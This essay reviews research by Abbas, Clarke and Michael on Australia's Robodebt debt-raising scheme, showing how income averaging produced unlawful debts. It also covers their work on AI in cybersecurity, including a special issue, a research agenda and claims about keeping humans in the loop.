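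Roger Clarke, the lead author, is a Canberra consultant with positions at two universities. He, Michael and Abbas began collecting material in January 2018, while the scheme was still running. They could not study the responsible agency, the Department of Human Services, from the inside, because it resisted requests for information even from the Ombudsman and a parliamentary committee. They relied on official reports, a Federal Court judgment and the findings of a Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry. They used news reports where they had nothing better.

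The Ombudsman's 2017 report needed particular care because it was sympathetic to the department, and the Royal Commission later found that senior officials had tried to mislead the Ombudsman. Clarke and his co-authors use its facts about the process but dispute much of its description. They did no interviews of their own, so their account of the distress of recipients and staff relies on testimony collected by others.

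### How the scheme produced debts

Australia pays these benefits every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. For years the department had compared recipients' reported income with tax records. Until 2016 a mismatch only started an inquiry, in which staff could ask an employer for pay records. The department sent more than 20,000 notices a year, and only about a quarter of the people who received one turned out to owe anything.

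In 2014 officials proposed automating most of this work. Recipients would have to find the old pay records themselves and enter the figures online. If they did not, the computer would divide their annual income by 26 and treat the result as their earnings for each fortnight. The department had used this method, called income averaging, since the early 1980s, but only as a last resort.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight in the first half of the financial year and nothing in the second half, when she claims unemployment benefit. She reports this correctly. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives her an income of A$1,000 in each, including those when she was out of work.

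In a simplified example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and the department deducts 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. Someone earning A$1,000 would lose A$400 and receive A$200. The department therefore concludes that it overpaid the woman by A$400 in each of 13 fortnights and sends her a bill for A$5,200, although she owes nothing. Averaging also understates her earnings while she was working, but this doesn't cancel the error because she claimed no benefit then.

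Whiteford (2021) points out in *Debt by design* that averaging works only for people who earn exactly the same amount each fortnight. In 2018, pay varied from one pay period to the next for about a quarter of Australian employees and 51 per cent of casual workers. Steady earnings were much rarer among the people the scheme mainly affected. Clarke and colleagues report that only 2 to 6 per cent of those on the two main benefits had them. According to Whiteford, nearly 70 per cent of the debts involved at least some averaging.

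In one case the department claimed just over A$3,200 from a former student and took her tax refund of about A$1,700 towards it. After she went to court, the department asked her employers for her pay records and reduced the debt to A$1.48.

### From legal advice to Royal Commission

In November 2014 government lawyers advised that using averaging in this way "would not be supported by law". Clarke and colleagues, drawing on the Royal Commission's report, write that senior executives suppressed the advice. Cabinet approved the scheme, and in its May 2015 budget announcement the government promised net savings of about A$1.5 billion.

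Staff first applied the new approach by hand. Full automation began in September 2016, and the department went from sending 20,000 notices a year to 20,000 a week. Some letters asked about earnings from seven years earlier. At first, the letters gave people 21 days to reply and didn't include a telephone number. Many who found a number waited three to six hours for an answer.

By December 2016 the press had explained what was wrong with the calculation, and by March 2017 tribunals had ruled against the department ten times. That year the tax office asked the department to stop using tax data for the scheme but kept supplying it. The department kept test cases out of the Federal Court until 2019. In November 2019, with a judgment imminent, the minister told the department to stop raising debts based only on averaging. The government admitted in May 2020 that such debts were unlawful, and the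 Royal Commission reported in July 2023.

The department had raised debts against 433,000 people, about 2 per cent of Australian adults. The government repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 of them and wrote off A$1.751 billion in claimed debts. The two sums overlap because the second covers all the debts, including those already paid.

### The people outside the system

Clarke, Michael and Abbas blame a largely technical view of the problem and the wish to save money. The department expected to process almost forty times as many reviews a year, yet it had fewer people in its call centres and at its counters than before the scheme. It also removed the staff who had checked each case. Clarke, Michael and Abbas argue that if those staff had still been checking, the number of notices would have been obvious inside the department and would probably have led to a review.

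They found almost no trace of information systems professionals in the official record. They suggest, without direct evidence, that executives may have kept these people out because they expected objections.

Clarke and his co-authors base their socio-technical frame on a 1977 model by Bostrom and Heinen that covers technology, tasks, people and structure inside one organisation. They add two groups from outside the organisation and want designers to consider the effects on both. External users include the recipients who had to enter their own pay records, a kind of unpaid data entry that Abbas and others had called "customer work" in a 2022 paper. Usees are people whom a system affects although they do not use it, such as a recipient's dependants.

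This would have changed the department's calculation, which counted the labour saved by no longer telephoning employers but not the time recipients spent looking for payslips. A debt of A$5,200 also affects a recipient's children.

The case study includes less about what happened to usees. The most striking testimony comes from a mother whose son killed himself after the department and then a debt collector had pursued him. But Clarke and colleagues do not estimate how many dependants the scheme affected or what they lost. The concept is therefore more useful for reminding designers of future systems to consider usees than for explaining what happened in this scheme.

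They also doubt whether their own remedies would have worked. They write that, with so much pressure from ministers and executives, the exercise of power may "entirely swamp" any attempt to consult the people affected. This is a serious problem for co-design, which Abbas recommends elsewhere, because co-design depends on an organisation willing to listen.

### A bad algorithm or a bad policy?

Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues (2022) had already studied Robodebt in *Algorithmic decision-making and system destructiveness* as a case of algorithmic decision-making, in which an organisation automates decisions that people used to make. They wanted to explain how such a harmful programme starts, why it continues and how it loses its legitimacy. The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* summarises their explanation: the algorithm was too simple for irregular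 work, the letters and website were confusing, nobody checked the results, governance was weak, and politicians who saw recipients as likely cheats had tunnel vision.

Most of this is compatible with what Clarke, Michael and Abbas found. In their teaching case *Managing unintended consequences of algorithmic decision-making*, Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues (2023) even ask students to analyse the agency as a socio-technical system. The two teams differ mainly in emphasis. Rinta-Kahila's team concentrates on the decision system and the organisation that ran it, while Clarke's team also looks at people outside it. Clarke's team could also use the Royal Commission's evidence, which did not exist when Rinta-Kahila's team finished its 2022 paper.

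That evidence makes tunnel vision a less convincing explanation, since executives who suppress legal advice have evidently understood it. It also weakens Clarke and colleagues' tentative conclusion that the agency was "so beguiled by the promise of transformative digitalisation" that it abandoned its responsibilities. Whiteford's view, which Clarke and his co-authors mention as an alternative, fits the facts better. He argues that Robodebt, unlike most policy failures, was intentional, because the debts had no legal basis from the start and the government continued after it had been warned.

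Preventing another such scheme depends on whether the algorithm or the policy was at fault. More testing might have prevented the harm if the fault was in the algorithm. But if the policy was at fault, testing would have shown only that the software did what the policy required, and somebody needed the power to stop it. Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023), a working paper also titled *Robodebt*, called for effective protection for whistleblowers, which would help with a bad policy. The published article omits this proposal.

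The working paper is also more direct about automation. It puts the scheme's net cost at about A$3 billion and expresses considerable doubt about any automated decision that could seriously harm people who get no explanation and have no recourse.

### Simple arithmetic and opaque AI

Robodebt's faulty rule was a division by 26 and used no machine learning. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) argues that the harm was entirely predictable because the algorithm was so simple.

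Clarke, Michael and Abbas agree that the technology was simple, and they think this makes the case more worrying. Since an agency could do so much damage with a rule that anyone can understand, they expect worse from machine learning, whose results are harder to audit and correct. They write that the currently fashionable forms of AI "preclude humanly-understandable explanations for decisions".

Robodebt cannot show whether they are right about machine learning. Government lawyers understood the problem in 2014 and journalists understood it in 2016, but the department continued the scheme until 2019, so a lack of understanding was not what kept it going. Still, the former student's pay records showed exactly where the calculation had gone wrong, and an opaque system would probably have made things harder for her. People need to understand a decision to challenge it, but even a successful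 challenge may not make an agency change its rule for everyone else.

### AI in cybersecurity

Abbas's work on AI and security grew out of six workshops held between January and June 2021, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to organise. One result was a white paper for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Cybersecurity* (Abbas, Michael and colleagues, 2023) describes how attackers and defenders can use AI. Attackers can find software flaws faster, write more convincing fraudulent emails, or plant errors in the data that a defender's system learns from. Defenders can detect intrusions, isolate infected machines and set up decoys.

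They mainly criticize security experts for paying too little attention to the people who get hurt. Someone can lose healthcare benefits or access to housing because of a data breach, so telling victims to change a password is not enough. They distinguish cybersafety, which protects people, from cybersecurity, which protects data, and say that governments have lacked ways to consult the public about either.

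Some of their evidence about AI is only opinion. For example, 51 per cent of 1,500 security and IT professionals surveyed in February 2023 expected ChatGPT to lead to a successful attack within a year, which shows how worried respondents were but not how likely an attack was.

The workshops also led to a special issue of TTS in June 2023. Its introduction, *Socio-Technical Ecosystem Considerations* (2023), contains a research agenda with four themes:

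- Security needs several disciplines, so employers should also hire people such as psychologists.
- Better technology has to reach ordinary organisations, where most significant breaches occur.
- Researchers should study the social, technical and environmental parts of security together.
- Human needs and values should come first, including people's ability to recognise a scam.

The hiring proposal is the easiest to act on. The agenda also lists 24 topics, from brain implants to international regulation, but does not rank them, so it would do little to help a funder who could afford only three.

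### The paradox of too much and too little AI

In *AI in Cybersecurity: The Paradox*, an editorial for the same issue, Michael, Abbas and Roussos (2023) argue that too little AI can leave an organisation in dire circumstances, because people cannot watch all the traffic on a modern network. They also argue that too much AI makes a complex system more vulnerable, because attackers can manipulate the AI and analysts who rely on it may feel safer than they are.

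This is a trade-off, and the editors do not explain how a company would find the right amount of AI. They also use "paradox" to mean that the same technology can serve both attackers and defenders, which would be true even if every company had the right amount.

In the editorial, Michael, Abbas and Roussos report that the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno compared AI to the atomic bomb at a 2018 conference, and that others had called for bans on generative AI or a pause in AI development. They use Moreno's comparison to ask what might happen if AI went unchecked, but do not themselves call for a ban or a pause. They want organisations to plan for a range of scenarios, train security teams drawn from several disciplines, and in most instances keep a person involved in decisions.

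### Can people catch what the machine misses?

To show where people fit in, the editors describe a cycle that security teams have borrowed from the military. A team observes traffic on the network, looks for unusual patterns, decides how to detect them, and acts. Software can then run the checks every few moments and alert a person when something looks wrong. The editors cite a claim that such software detects 99 per cent of attacks and say, without giving evidence, that a person "may well" catch the remaining 1 per cent.

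There is a practical reason to doubt it. Suppose a company's network handles a million events a day, 100 of which belong to attacks, and the software finds 99 of those. To find the last one, an analyst would have to search nearly a million events that the software has passed as harmless, which is the job people could not manage in the first place. If the software also raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of harmless events, the analyst has about 10,000 false alarms to deal with as well.

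Another paper in the same issue gives a further reason for caution. Sankini Rancha Godage and colleagues tested how well people recognise morphed photographs, which blend two or more faces so that the picture resembles each person. According to the issue's introduction, people were less accurate than all four of the algorithms tested, and even experienced observers missed many of the fakes. People could still catch some fakes that the algorithms miss, so to settle the question, researchers would have to check whether people and algorithms make the same mistakes.

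Robodebt provides better evidence for human involvement. When staff still checked the computer's matches, about three quarters of the people who received notices turned out to owe nothing. But the staff were correcting false alarms, which is a different task from finding what the computer had missed. This suggests that organisations should have people review the cases a machine flags before acting on them. To catch attacks the software misses, they may do better to encourage employees to report strange phone calls, which the software has no record of.

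The editors also argue that "meaning-making" is uniquely human, but they do not say what this would help an analyst do. The 2019 method for autonomous robots, which compares a machine's decisions with an ethical person's, is more precise. A similar test would help a security manager decide which alerts need a human.

In June 2023, Michael, Abbas and Roussos also thought everyday automated cyberwarfare was still "some way off", although they saw AI security tools developing rapidly. They gave no timescale, and a judgement that old is a poor guide to what AI can do now.

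### Her position on AI risk

Abbas does not appear to have published anything on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, or on whether AI could cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. This does not show whether she thinks these risks are large or small. She also does not appear to have published anything on AI in 2025 or 2026. The bibliographic database CSAuthors lists at least 31 papers by her between 2010 and 2024, ending with the Robodebt study and an article on extended reality.

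Two earlier titles relate more closely to automated decisions and AI. She contributed *Maintaining control over AI*, with Michael and Pitt, to a 2021 debate on human control. In 2022 she was the first author of a paper on machine learning and the concentration of power.

The June 2023 issue also included a paper by Matti Minkkinen and Matti Mäntymäki that divides AI governance into an "easy" problem, making an organisation's use of AI comply with laws and social values, and a "hard" one, dealing with AI as a technology that transforms whole societies. Most of what Abbas has written about automated decisions concerns the easy problem. Robodebt suggests that even this problem can be very difficult, since the department had legal advice against a simple calculation and took five years to stop using it.
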